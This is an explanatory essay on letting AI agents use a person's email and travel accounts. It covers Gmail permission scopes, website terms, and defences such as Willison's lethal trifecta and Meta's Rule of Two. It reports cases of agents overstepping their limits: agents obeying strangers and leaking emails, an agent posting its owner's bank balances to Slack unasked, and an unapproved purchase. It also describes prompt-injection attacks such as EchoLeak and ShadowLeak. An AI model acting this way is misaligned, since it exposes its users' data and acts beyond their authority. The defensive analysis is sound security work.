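The argument against letting a site refuse is that Maya may already do everything she is asking the agent to do. She can search the site, choose a room and pay for it, and the hotel gets the same guest either way. A site that insists she do the clicking herself is controlling how she spends her time more than what happens in her account. Its reasons may also be self-serving. Perplexity said that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon also launched its own agent products in 2025, so it has an interest in which agents its customers use. If companies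 may choose their customers' agents, they will probably favor the ones that suit their own interests.

Giving legal force to every website's preferences raises a broader worry. Goldman fears there would be so many contractual barriers that people would get into serious legal trouble for not checking whether each site allowed them to visit in the way they did. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports Perplexity, warns that liability would discourage journalism and research.

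Amazon's argument starts from its ownership of the servers. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and to online travel agencies that sell airline seats. On this view, Perplexity and Meta are businesses building a product on top of another business, not friends running an errand, and they should ask first. Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see people's passwords or payment methods. eWeek adds that automated visits complicate Amazon's advertising business, because the company has to identify them before it bills advertisers.

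The security argument seems to me the strongest of these, even though Amazon's evidence for it in court was weak. A popular agent that attackers can fool may expose many accounts at once, and the website will have to deal with the fraud claims and angry customers. If the site had to win a lawsuit before it could block the agent, those accounts could stay exposed in the meantime. Goldman accepts that website operators need this power to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

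The restaurant comparison is weaker. A delivery app lists the restaurant on its own menu, sets fees and comes between the restaurant and its customers. A friend who collects a meal for a customer does none of this, and no sensible restaurant would object. Maya's agent is between the two. It runs an errand for her, but the company behind it does the same for its other users and may hope to steer where they shop.

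It seems reasonable that Maya's permission should protect the agent's maker from being treated as a hacker, so long as the agent does what she asked. It seems less reasonable to require a website to admit any agent a customer brings. A compromise might require agents to identify themselves, and in return allow websites to refuse them only for reasons such as security or excessive traffic, and not because they ignore the advertisements. At the moment, an agent that identifies itself honestly may be blocked, and a website can't treat careful agents better than careless ones if it can't recognise agents at all.

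### Reading the travel site's terms

Maya doesn't have to settle any of this to book a hotel, but she should read the travel site's terms before she lends the agent her session. She should look first for a rule about automated access, which may use words like "robot", "scraper" or "automated means" and never mention AI. The company may have written the rule years ago to stop competitors from copying its prices, but if the wording covers any automated use of the site, it probably covers her agent. Some rules make an exception for software the company has approved, so she should also check whether the site has an official way for agents to book, and use it if it does.

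She should then check whether the company lets anyone else use her account, and what it can do if she breaks the rules. Losing a booking the night before a trip, or her loyalty points, would be worse than losing the account itself. She will probably be responsible for whatever the agent books under her login, so the cancellation policy matters more than usual, and a non-refundable room is a poor choice for the agent's first booking.

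Maya would also want to check the agent's own terms to learn whether it runs in her browser or on the company's servers, whether it identifies itself to websites, what the company keeps from the pages the agent sees, and who pays if it books the wrong dates. American rulings may be little help if another country's law governs the travel site's contract.

If the website's terms forbid agents, or if Maya can't tell whether they do, the agent can still suggest a few hotels using other sources, and she can book one herself.

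## Working out which permissions a task needs

Once Maya knows that a service will accept an agent, she must decide how much of her account the agent can access. She can list the operations in the task, find the narrowest permission that covers each one, and write down what else that permission allows. People tend to skip the last step, but it matters most because services design permissions to suit many applications, so few match one person's task exactly.

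An operation is something the service does at a program's request, such as returning a message. "File my newsletters" is too vague to be an operation, but it breaks down into listing recent messages, looking at each closely enough to recognise a newsletter, creating a "Newsletters" label if there isn't one, and moving the newsletters under it. Answering requests to meet involves listing and reading messages, perhaps checking a calendar, and writing and sending a reply. This second list is partly a guess, since the agent chooses which steps to take.

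Google describes all of Gmail's permissions, called scopes, on one page. Each of its *Method* pages covers one operation of the Gmail API (the interface through which programs use Gmail) and lists the scopes that the operation accepts, any one of which is enough. Checking both the scope's description and the *Method* page is useful because the short description can be misleading.

The company that makes the agent should do most of this work, since it decides which scopes to request. Maya normally sees only the requested scopes on the consent screen, but she can't judge them without some idea of what the task needs.

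### Gmail's scopes

Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, partly because users grant limited, clearly described access more readily. It sorts the scopes into three classes, which determine how closely it reviews an application that requests them. These are the main ones for ordinary applications:

| Scope | What it allows | What Maya might not expect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
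| gmail.labels | See and edit the list of labels | Can't put a label on a message | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.send | Send mail | Can write to anyone, but can't read replies | Sensitive |
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the text of messages | Headers include subject lines, where some services put login codes | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Read messages and settings | Covers the whole mailbox, including password-reset links | Restricted |
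| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail | Can't allow drafts without sending | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send mail, and change the labels on messages | An agent that only files mail needs it | Restricted |
| gmail.insert | Add messages to the mailbox | Can plant a message that nobody sent | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.basic | Change settings and filters | Can switch on an automatic reply | Restricted |
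| mail.google.com | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail | Can't create filters, despite its breadth | Restricted |

### Filing the newsletters

Gmail files messages by label. The inbox is a label, so filing a newsletter means adding the "Newsletters" label and removing the "INBOX" label.

The gmail.labels scope lets an agent create a "Newsletters" label but not apply it to messages. Changing the labels on a message requires gmail.modify or full access (there is a third scope, but only for administrators). An agent with gmail.labels could still do some damage by deleting labels. When a program deletes a label, Google removes it from every message that carried it, so the agent could undo years of filing, although the messages themselves would survive.

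That leaves gmail.modify as the narrowest scope for filing a message. It also lets the agent read everything in the mailbox, send email to anyone as Maya, and move mail to the trash. The agent can't skip the trash and delete messages permanently, but Gmail deletes trashed messages after 30 days, so Maya would have to notice they were missing before then.

Google's current description of gmail.modify begins "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account" and doesn't mention labels. Maya might reasonably suspect a newsletter agent that asked for this scope, even though its maker had picked the narrowest one that would work. An older, machine-readable description from Google called the same scope "View and modify but not delete your email", which sounds much closer to filing, but the scope already allowed sending drafts. The current wording is a better warning, but it makes it harder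 to see why a filing agent would ask for the scope.

The agent could probably recognise most newsletters without opening them. Bulk mail usually carries a header with an unsubscribe link, and the gmail.metadata scope is enough to see it. With that scope alone, the agent can't use Gmail's search, but it can list the messages in the inbox and check their headers one at a time. However, scopes are cumulative, so once the agent also has gmail.modify to file what it finds, it can read the text of every message.

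Maya can avoid granting gmail.modify if Gmail does the filing. A Gmail filter is a standing rule that acts on incoming mail, and Google's *Manage Gmail filters* includes a code sample that labels and archives mail from a mailing list using only gmail.labels and gmail.settings.basic. The agent could find the newsletters through their headers, create the label, and set up filters for their senders. Maya could then revoke the agent's access, and the filters would keep working. They wouldn't sort the newsletters already in her inbox, and she would need a new filter for each new subscription.

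The gmail.settings.basic permission also allows more than the task needs, though the excess is different. A filter can send messages straight to the trash, or mark the travel site's security warnings as read and remove them from the inbox before Maya sees them. It can also forward mail, but only to an address verified through Gmail. Google doesn't let ordinary applications set up automatic forwarding for the whole account. But it does let any program with this permission change the vacation reply, so an agent with no permission to send mail could still have Gmail answer everyone who writes to Maya with text the agent chose. Any filter the agent created, harmful or useful, would keep working after the agent's access ended.

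Even so, filters seem the better choice for newsletters, because the agent can never open a password-reset link. She could narrow its access further by having it suggest filters and creating them herself. The agent would then need only gmail.metadata, and she would spend a few minutes in her settings.

### Answering requests to meet

Headers aren't enough for the second job, because people put "Can we meet on Thursday?" in the body of a message. The agent needs gmail.readonly, which lets it read the whole mailbox. A program with this scope can use the same queries as Gmail's search box and include spam and trash in the results. Because the program chooses the query, a well-behaved agent might search only for recent unread mail, but the same permission allows a search for "verification code", and the results could let the agent into her other accounts.

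To send mail, an agent needs gmail.send, gmail.compose, gmail.modify or full access. Of these, gmail.send is the narrowest, so the narrowest combination for an agent that answers people is gmail.readonly with gmail.send. The agent can still read everything and write to anyone, but it can't relabel mail or move it to the trash, as it could with gmail.modify, so it couldn't hide a password-reset email. Maya can also refuse one of the two scopes, whereas she has to accept or refuse gmail.modify as a whole.

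The owner may prefer the agent to write drafts that she checks and sends herself. No Gmail scope, including gmail.compose, permits drafts alone. Google accepts the same three scopes for creating a draft and for sending one: gmail.compose, gmail.modify and full access. An agent that can save a draft can therefore send it. If the agent's maker promises that it only writes drafts, the promise may well be true, but Gmail doesn't enforce it.

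The more cautious arrangement needs the broader permission, gmail.compose. Like gmail.send, it allows sending, but it also lets the agent change or delete drafts that Maya wrote herself. The agent would need gmail.readonly as well, because gmail.compose doesn't let it read messages she has received. To be sure that nothing is sent without her, Maya has to grant gmail.readonly alone, have the agent show its proposed reply in its own window, and paste the text into Gmail herself. This is clumsy, but Gmail would refuse any attempt by the agent to send mail.

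The agent may also need to know whether she is free on Thursday. Google Calendar has a scope that suits this fairly well, because it shows when a user is busy without revealing what the appointments are. Gmail has no equivalent, such as a scope for mail from people asking to meet. Such a scope would be much harder to build, since somebody would have to decide which messages count as requests to meet.

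Gmail does have narrower scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run in a panel beside the user's mail. One scope lets an add-on view messages and another lets it write drafts and send email, but both apply only while the user is interacting with the add-on. Maya could open a meeting request, click on the add-on, and have it write a reply. This would suit someone who gets three such requests a week, but not someone who wants an agent to answer them while she sleeps.

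### Microsoft's separate permission for sending

Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Outlook mail, separates writing from sending. An application with the permission Mail.ReadWrite can read, create, change and delete messages, but it needs a second permission, Mail.Send, to send them. An older reference from Nylas, whose software connects applications to Gmail and Outlook, lists gmail.modify for Google and Mail.ReadWrite for Microsoft as the minimum permissions for changing a message. Only gmail.modify also allows sending, so the two are not equivalent, although they appear so in that comparison.

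If Maya had an Outlook account, a newsletter agent with Mail.ReadWrite could move messages between folders but couldn't forward her invoices to a stranger. She could also let the agent write drafts that only she could send, which isn't possible with Gmail.

The separation helps less with reading. Mail.ReadWrite covers the whole mailbox, including login codes, and an agent that can also open web pages might leak what it has read by putting it into a web address. A misled agent could also add a recipient or an attachment to one of Maya's half-finished drafts, and she might send it without looking again. This is still better than the agent sending the message itself, because she has a chance to catch the change.

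Microsoft's design also shows that no technical barrier prevents Gmail from offering a drafts-only scope. Google could presumably add one, along with a scope for changing the labels on messages without opening or sending them. Existing applications could keep their current scopes. Each new scope would add a checkbox that users might misunderstand, but "may write drafts" and "may send mail" are easy to tell apart, and people care about the difference.

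### What Google checks before an application can ask

Google limits developers' choice of scopes. Non-sensitive scopes require only basic verification of the application, and sensitive ones require more. For restricted scopes, Google's *Restricted scope verification* describes a longer process that can take several weeks. The application must be a type that Google permits for those scopes. Its developer must explain why narrower scopes wouldn't be enough and submit a video showing how users grant access and what the application does with it.

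If the application can access restricted data from or through a server, it also needs a security assessment by a Google-approved independent assessor at least every 12 months. This rule probably covers most commercial mail agents, since their makers' servers handle the mail. A company can't avoid it by using older mail protocols, because Google's *Restricted Scopes* counts any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3 as restricted.

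This gives Maya some protection, because somebody other than the developer has asked whether the permissions are necessary and has checked that the company can store her data securely and delete it when she asks. But a company can pass such an assessment and still sell an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection, such as one that follows instructions in a stranger's email, because the assessment mainly covers how the company looks after data rather than how the agent behaves.

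The classes are a poor guide to what an agent could do in Maya's name. Even viewing only labels and headers requires a restricted scope, while sending mail as Maya requires only a sensitive one. This ordering makes sense if the main danger is a company that collects people's private correspondence, but permission to send is clearly worse if the danger is a confused agent that writes to her clients.

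### When Maya runs the agent herself

Some agents are programs that people install on their own computers. The user may have to register their own client with Google and paste its ID and secret into the program, rather than use a client ID that belongs to the program's maker. Google's review normally doesn't apply to such a client, because Google exempts applications used only by the developer or a few people the developer knows personally. Maya would click past a warning that Google hasn't verified the application, then grant restricted scopes to her own client with no video or security assessment.

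The exemption is reasonable for the people it seems meant for, such as a programmer who writes a script to tidy her own mailbox. She doesn't need protection from herself, and making her pay for an assessment would be absurd. The exemption fits Maya less well. She is formally the developer, but she didn't write the agent and has probably copied the setup from somebody's instructions. The program may still send her mail to a company that runs the language model. The warning is also less useful to her than it should be, because she will see it whether the program is safe or dangerous, and the instructions will tell her to ignore it.

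She does gain some control. If the program lets her edit the list of scopes, she can remove gmail.modify and see what stops working. She can also leave her Google project in "Testing" status, which limits the client to accounts she has listed and makes refresh tokens for Gmail expire after seven days. Renewing the grant every week would be annoying, but an agent she forgot about would soon lose its access.

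An employer can similarly use an exemption for applications that serve only its own organisation, though an administrator may have to approve them.

### Requests that are broader than the task

An agent can have more access than its task needs because the service offers no narrower permission, as with filing in Gmail, or because its developer asked for too much. The second problem is easier to fix, but the reasons for it are understandable. A developer who wants to add features later may request a broad scope to avoid sending every user back to the consent screen. Another may use IMAP so that the same code works with many mail services. IMAP access to Gmail requires the mail.google.com scope, even though Google tells developers to reserve that scope for applications that delete mail immediately and permanently.

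Default settings can also lead to broad permission requests. EmailEngine, which connects other companies' software to mailboxes, requests gmail.modify by default and labels this option "Full access", according to its *Gmail API Scopes Reference*. The settings panel also has one-click buttons for reading only, for sending only, and for reading and sending without gmail.modify. This is only one product, so it doesn't show how common such defaults are among agents. But if a company's agent asks for gmail.modify, Maya could ask the company which feature would break without it.

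Even the right permission for a task can give an agent more power than the task needs. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this other kind of excess in *Beyond OAuth*. They built a set of 100 ordinary tasks and 634 improper requests across five kinds of service, including banking, travel and shopping. In some of the improper requests, the agent used an operation the user had allowed but changed details such as the amount or recipient of a transfer. A check based on OAuth scopes let all of these through.

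This result is close to true by definition. A scope of that kind permits "transfer money" without limiting the amount or the recipient, so it can't catch a wrong amount. The experiment doesn't measure how often real agents go wrong, but it does show why Maya's third step is necessary even after she has found the narrowest permission. Of the 100 tasks in the set, 44 take at least three separate requests to a service and 26 take at least five, so even an ordinary errand can involve more operations than the owner had in mind.

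Sharma and colleagues conclude that finer scopes can't solve the problem. Each combination of amount and recipient would need its own scope, and some amounts aren't known until the task is under way, as when a user asks to transfer a quarter of an account's balance. They propose a system in which each service works out from the user's own request what it should allow. They are right that no fixed list of scopes could match every task exactly, but finer scopes would still be useful. A permission to write drafts but not send them, or to spend at most $300, would still allow some mistakes but rule out the ones Maya has most reason to fear.

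### The hotel booking

On the travel site, Maya can easily list the operations her agent needs: search for rooms on her dates, compare a few, enter her name, and pay. She can't get past the second step because the site has no consent screen for the agent and no scopes to choose from. The only permission she can give the agent is her logged-in session.

Maya can still write down what else it allows. The agent could cancel her other trips, spend her loyalty points, read the passport details she saved for a flight, or book a second room. The list is different for every site and no reference page gives it, so she would have to click through her own account menu and note what she finds, including anything she forgot she had stored. The agent can't misuse anything she deletes, such as an old card or a passport number.

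A scope that let the agent "make bookings" and nothing else would be a great improvement, because it would protect her other trips and her passport details. It would still have the weakness that Sharma and colleagues describe, since the agent could use the same permission to pay for two nights in a modest room or a month in a suite.

Listing the operations is useful even without scopes, because some of them don't need Maya's account. Anyone can search a travel site and compare rooms without logging in, so the agent can do that in a separate browser profile where she has never signed in, with no access to her saved card or past trips. Only the payment needs her session, and by then she knows which room she is paying for and what it should cost.

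## How other people's messages can misuse the agent's access

Anyone who writes to Maya has some influence over what her agent does within the limits she can set. The agent has to read at least part of each message to tell a newsletter from a request to meet, and it has her access rights while it reads.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, somebody types part of a database command into a web form that asks for, say, a surname, and the website runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately. Language models have no separation nearly as reliable. The owner's instructions and the text of an email end up in one long sequence, and the model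 can't reliably weigh each instruction according to its source. This weakness is hard to remove because an agent's usefulness depends on the model following plain-English instructions, such as Maya's "file my newsletters."

Willison complains that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker has forbidden. Developers who make this mistake tend to dismiss prompt injection, since a rude or reckless answer mostly embarrasses the company that sells the model. In a prompt injection, a third party's attack harms the user.

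An agent that acts on such a message is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If it sends Maya's invoices to an outsider, Gmail is working correctly, because she did give the agent permission to send email. Gmail doesn't check whether Maya or someone else wanted the email sent, and the request doesn't include that information.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point for companies. A valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorized to do there, so security teams should verify whom it is acting for. This is good advice for a company that runs both the agent and the systems it uses, but Maya doesn't run either of them.

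Hardy's remedy, capabilities, is also harder to apply here. Someone who asks to meet Maya on Thursday has no rights to her accounts that they could pass to the agent, yet a useful answer depends on her calendar. The agent has to use Maya's rights to help the stranger, within limits. Some experimental systems try to set those limits in software by tracking where each piece of data may go, but most agents rely on the model's judgement.

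### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

In 2025, Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office workers, leak an organisation's data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack, known as EchoLeak, into parts that look fairly harmless separately. An outsider could email an employee. Copilot could search the organisation's files and mail, and it followed instructions in the text it found. Its output could also trigger a request to an outside server. By combining these, an attacker could use an email to make Copilot fetch data from elsewhere in the organisation and put it into a request that the attacker could see.

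The victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service and reported no known use of it against customers. *EchoLeak* (2025) presents the attack as the first real-world case of its kind in a product already in use, though Willison lists related leaks in ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack from 2023 and 2024.

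ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, is closer to Maya's situation because it involved Gmail. In this mode, ChatGPT works through many sources without supervision and writes a report. *ShadowLeak* (2025), by Radware, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that one email could make the agent leak sensitive data from the inbox if the user had connected Gmail and let the agent browse the web. The email contained instructions that a person wouldn't notice but the agent would read. They led the agent to collect private data and then visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker.

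Radware also calls this a zero-click attack. The user didn't have to click anything in the email, but did first have to ask for research that drew on the web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) says that Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and that it was fixed in early August. Radware sells security products and benefits from alarming news, but it says OpenAI confirmed the flaw.

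Nobody has publicly identified a victim of either attack. This is only partly reassuring, because a victim of ShadowLeak would have had little chance of noticing. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or an employer's monitoring software.

The agent in ShadowLeak could send the owner's data out through web browsing, so it didn't need permission to send mail. An owner who granted gmail.readonly but refused gmail.send would still have been exposed, perhaps without realizing it. Gmail's consent screen would not have warned her, because browsing isn't a Gmail permission.

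Willison observes that companies usually fix such flaws quickly by blocking the route the data took. This is sensible, but it leaves the model as easy to fool as before, and it works best when one company builds the whole product. He worries more about users who assemble their own agents with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. If Maya combines one company's mail tool with another's browsing tool, neither company can protect her from attacks that use both.

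### When a stranger simply asks

An outsider may be able to misuse an agent's access by asking openly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether agents with access to email would follow orders from people who weren't their owners. Some of these people had no connection to the laboratory, and the owners had never mentioned them to the agents. They asked the agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only when a request looked obviously suspicious, such as one for their own configuration files.

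The agents also did errands that made no sense from the owner's point of view, such as trying to put a stranger's image on the web. The researchers point out that the owner pays for the computing even when the errand is harmless.

This case study can't establish how often agents in general obey strangers, and a maker could probably reduce the problem by telling its agent more clearly whom to obey. But the pattern of refusals suggests that the agents considered whether a request looked harmful, when they should also have considered whether the sender was entitled to make it. A polite request for Maya's travel dates is harmless when it comes from her sister, but a stranger could misuse the answer.

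Telling the agent to obey only Maya wouldn't quite solve this either, because the second job she gave it consists of doing things other people ask for, like finding a free hour on Thursday. She would have to say which requests from strangers it may grant, and she can't foresee them all.

### How reliable a defence would have to be

Newer models may well resist hostile messages better than 2025 models did. How much better they need to be depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", because that would be a failing grade in web security.

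Even if each hostile message is unlikely to work, an attacker who sends enough of them will probably succeed. If each message has a chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, an attacker who sends 20 messages has a 64% chance of success. If p is 1%, it takes about 100 messages to get nearly the same chance, and an attacker can easily send that many to a mailbox.

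The attempts wouldn't really be independent, because an agent that sees through one message will probably see through a similar one. That helps Maya, but an attacker can also test messages on his own copy of the agent and send only the ones that work, perhaps to many people at once. A message that fooled the agent once in a thousand times would still succeed in about 100 of 100,000 mailboxes.

For the same reason, a published attack success rate means little unless readers know how many attempts the testers had, whether they could revise an attack after it failed, whether the maker's filters were on, and what counted as success. A test can count an attack as successful if the agent merely repeats a planted sentence in a summary, which does much less harm than emailing Maya's invoices to a stranger.

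### Shane Mac's bank balances

An agent can also leak private data without an attacker. Shane Mac, a startup's chief executive, used two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. According to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, he gave one, named "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack. An employee then alerted him to a Slack post listing his account balances, the costs of a house project, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance. The agent had posted it "As me", Mac wrote in a message quoted in Tangermann's *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (2026).

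The read-only permission worked as intended, and no money moved. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) explains that Grok connects to banks through Plaid, an intermediary between banks and applications, and doesn't receive the user's bank credentials. But read-only permission restricts only what an agent can do at the bank, not where it sends what it has read.

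Accounts of how the report reached Slack differ. Mac said that his agent had mixed up chat groups with similar names and had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, which relies on the German technology site t3n, reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did. The second agent reportedly treated the executives' channel as a sensible place for a report from a "CFO". The page description of Ancell (2026), *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, adds that the agents shared one cloud computer. These accounts could all be true. Mac also wrote that nobody had asked for the post, so it isn't clear what the ambiguous instruction was.

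Executives could see the report for about two hours, according to Heute. SpaceXAI told Mac that it had fixed the problem, and he switched off all his personal connections for the time being.

Mac used one agent that could see his bank accounts and another that could post to Slack, and thought this kept his personal and professional information apart. A careful person would do much the same. But if the agents could pass information to each other, together they could do whatever a single agent with both connections could do. Maya should therefore count agents as one if they share a computer or a memory, or can send each other messages.

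### Judging permissions together

To steal Maya's data by writing to her, an attacker needs his text to reach the agent, the agent to have access to something worth stealing, and a way for that information to get back to him. If any of these is missing, the theft fails, however easily the agent is fooled. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta", and advises users to avoid it entirely.

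This rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists persuasion. It is also easy to break by accident, since owners usually grant permissions one at a time and each may seem reasonable. Applied to some of the arrangements Maya has considered, it gives these results:

| What the agent can use | Strangers' text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.send alone | No | Only what Maya tells it | Yes |
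| gmail.readonly, with replies shown in the agent's own window | Yes | Yes | Only if the window loads images or links |
| gmail.readonly and web browsing | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the addresses it opens |
| gmail.readonly and gmail.send | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gmail.metadata and gmail.settings.basic | Yes, in subject lines | Some, including login codes | Yes, through the vacation reply |
| A browser profile with no logins | Yes | Only what Maya tells it | Yes |
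| Her session on the travel site | Yes, in hotel descriptions and reviews | Yes | Probably, through messages to hotels |

The risk is least obvious in the row with gmail.metadata and gmail.settings.basic, but even this cautious arrangement for newsletters has the whole problem on a small scale. A stranger can write a subject line that the agent reads, the agent can see login codes in other subject lines, and a vacation reply can send text to whoever writes next. The attack would be awkward, and an agent that spends five minutes setting up filters gives an attacker little time. But it is another reason for Maya to create the filters herself from the agent's suggestions, because an agent with only gmail.metadata can't send data out through Gmail.

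Of the three ingredients, a way to send data out is generally the hardest to eliminate. Willison counts any tool that can load an image, request a web page or even show the user a link to click. Sometimes one tool supplies all three ingredients. His example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public comments that anyone may write, open private projects and publish changes. A mail connector that can read and send messages is much the same.

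### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea but is more permissive. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change something or communicate externally. A session here means a run of the agent that starts with nothing from earlier tasks in its context. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three properties should act only with a person's approval or another reliable check.

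Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. If a hotel's description led Maya's agent to book the most expensive suite, Willison's rule as he states it wouldn't apply, because no data would have been stolen. Meta's rule covers this case because a booking changes something.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads its owner's inbox and sends replies. It offers a way to remove each property, and each has a cost:

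- Without [A], the bot reads only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. For Maya, this would mean that a new client who asked to meet got no answer. It isn't completely safe either, because friends forward other people's messages and sometimes lose control of their accounts.
- Without [B], the bot has no sensitive data, as in a test environment. That is little use to someone who wants help with her actual mail.
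- Without [C], the bot can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The last option suits Maya best, but a list of trusted recipients wouldn't help much with meeting requests, because the people she most needs to answer may not be on it. Letting the agent reply only to people who wrote to her wouldn't be safe, because an attacker could write to her and receive information from her account in the reply. So Maya has to check the drafts, which means the agent can't answer people while she sleeps.

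Meta admits that the rule fits such background jobs badly, and that people sometimes approve a warning without reading it. A check can also miss some of the agent's actions. Mint reports that Annica Benning, who used an agent from the startup Instinct, received a link to approve any credit card purchase. She says the agent bought her a bikini without her approval, and she thinks the check missed the purchase because the agent paid with store credit.

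Meta says the rule also leaves out some dangers, including spam, excessive privileges and the agent's own mistakes. Mac's case was apparently such a mistake, and his two agents might each have passed the test separately. An agent with only gmail.send and web browsing might pass too, since it can't read Maya's mail, but a hostile web page could still get it to write to people in her name. The rule catches this only if her right to send counts as a "sensitive system", which it probably should.

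Both rules forbid, or at least slow down, the assistant that many people want, even though neither EchoLeak nor ShadowLeak has a known victim. Meta makes agents, so it has an interest in a rule that leaves room for them, while Willison loses nothing by recommending abstinence. Still, the rules' strictness seems justified for a mailbox that can reset other passwords, because one successful attack could expose far more than the agent's convenience is worth. It seems less justified for an account that receives only newsletters. The rules treat private data as either present or absent, but Maya can also reduce how much of it the agent sees.

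Meta's imaginary examples come close to a workable plan for booking the hotel. In one, a research assistant uses a browser with no saved logins, and Maya's agent could search for rooms the same way. In another, a travel assistant has access to the user's private information, but it asks for confirmation before every reservation or deposit. It also can't open web addresses it has composed itself, which would block a leak like ShadowLeak. Maya could start a fresh run for the booking and give it only the hotel's name, the dates and the price she expects, so that nothing else from the search carries over. The travel site's pages would still contain text written by hotels and guests, so she should press "Book" herself.

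## Choosing whose account the agent uses

How much an attacker can steal through an agent depends largely on whose account the agent works in. If Maya's agent has its own mailbox, a stranger who fools it can't reach the ten years of mail in hers. But the agent can't file anything in her mailbox either. She can choose from four arrangements, none of which suits all three of her jobs.

She can share her password or her logged-in browser, or she can give the agent an OAuth grant on her mailbox. She can also open an account for the agent and make it a delegate of her mailbox, as Gmail allows. Or she can leave the agent's account unconnected and send it only the messages it needs, by forwarding them or by copying the agent into a conversation. If her mail is at Gmail, the four compare like this:

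| | Password or logged-in browser | OAuth grant on Maya's mailbox | Agent's account as a delegate | Agent's own mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | Everything Maya can, plus any other site where the browser is logged in | Whatever the scopes cover, from headers to the whole mailbox | All her mail, but not her account settings | What she sends it, and what anyone else sends it |
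| What recipients see | Maya's address | Maya's address | Maya's address "via" the agent's, unless the label is off | The agent's address |
| What the log records | Maya, perhaps in an odd location | The application that holds the grant | The agent's login, under its own name | The agent's activity in its own account, and nothing in Maya's |
| How Maya switches it off | Change the password and end open sessions | Revoke the grant | Remove the delegate | Stop forwarding and close the mailbox |
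| What a hijacker gets | Her mail, the accounts it can reset, and perhaps the mailbox itself | What the scopes allow, which may include reset links | Her mail, including reset links, and the power to write as her | The messages in that mailbox, and the power to write as her agent |

An attacker can hijack an agent by tricking it or by stealing its credential. A trick works only while the agent is running, and only through the tools it has. A thief with Maya's password can come back whenever he likes and may be able to lock her out. A company that runs agents on OAuth grants also stores refresh tokens for all its customers, so a break-in there could expose thousands of mailboxes even if nobody tricked Maya's agent.

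The OAuth column varies the most, and an agent with gmail.modify has nearly as much power over her mail as a delegate.

The last column holds only if Maya limits what she forwards to the agent's mailbox. Nylas, which sells mailboxes for agents, tells Gmail users to connect one by choosing "Forward a copy of incoming mail". That setting sends the agent everything that arrives from then on, including password-reset links, which removes most of the benefit of a separate mailbox. A Gmail filter that forwards mail only from senders she has chosen would keep that benefit.

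### Microsoft's three access patterns

Companies that use agents in Microsoft's office software face a similar choice. An agent can act on behalf of a signed-in user, with that person's permissions. Microsoft's example is a support agent that reads the tickets its user may read. An agent can also act as an application, with nobody signed in, as when it summarises system events overnight. Or it can have its own user identity, so people can add it to a Teams chat or share a document with it as they would with a colleague.

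Acting on behalf of a user corresponds to Maya's OAuth grant, and giving the agent its own user identity resembles giving it its own mailbox. Acting as an application has no close equivalent in a personal account, because an administrator normally decides what the application may access. The patterns don't include sharing a password.

Microsoft describes an agent's access on behalf of a user as ephemeral, because it lasts only for a request. An agent with its own identity has "persistent, accumulative access". It can open only what people share with it, but they keep sharing and have little reason to revoke access. After a year, the agent may be able to open more than any of the people who talk to it. Microsoft warns that, without guardrails, all of them might get answers drawn from everything the agent can open. For example, the agent could include an email that one person forwarded to it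 in an answer to someone else.

In Microsoft's own sales agent, software outside the model removes unrelated deals from the context before the agent answers a customer. Microsoft doesn't enforce anything similar on other companies' agents.

The warning applies to Maya on a smaller scale. Her agent's mailbox starts empty, but after a year of meeting requests it could contain her clients' phone numbers and the dates of her holidays. Because people press "reply all", the agent may also keep receiving emails long after it has arranged a meeting, including a contract somebody attaches later. It might then use an old client's emails to answer a new client's question. Maya can reduce this risk by deleting conversations after each meeting and clearing the agent's memory if it has one. Microsoft describes a more thorough version for companies, in which software creates a temporary identity for one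 interaction and deletes it when the session ends.

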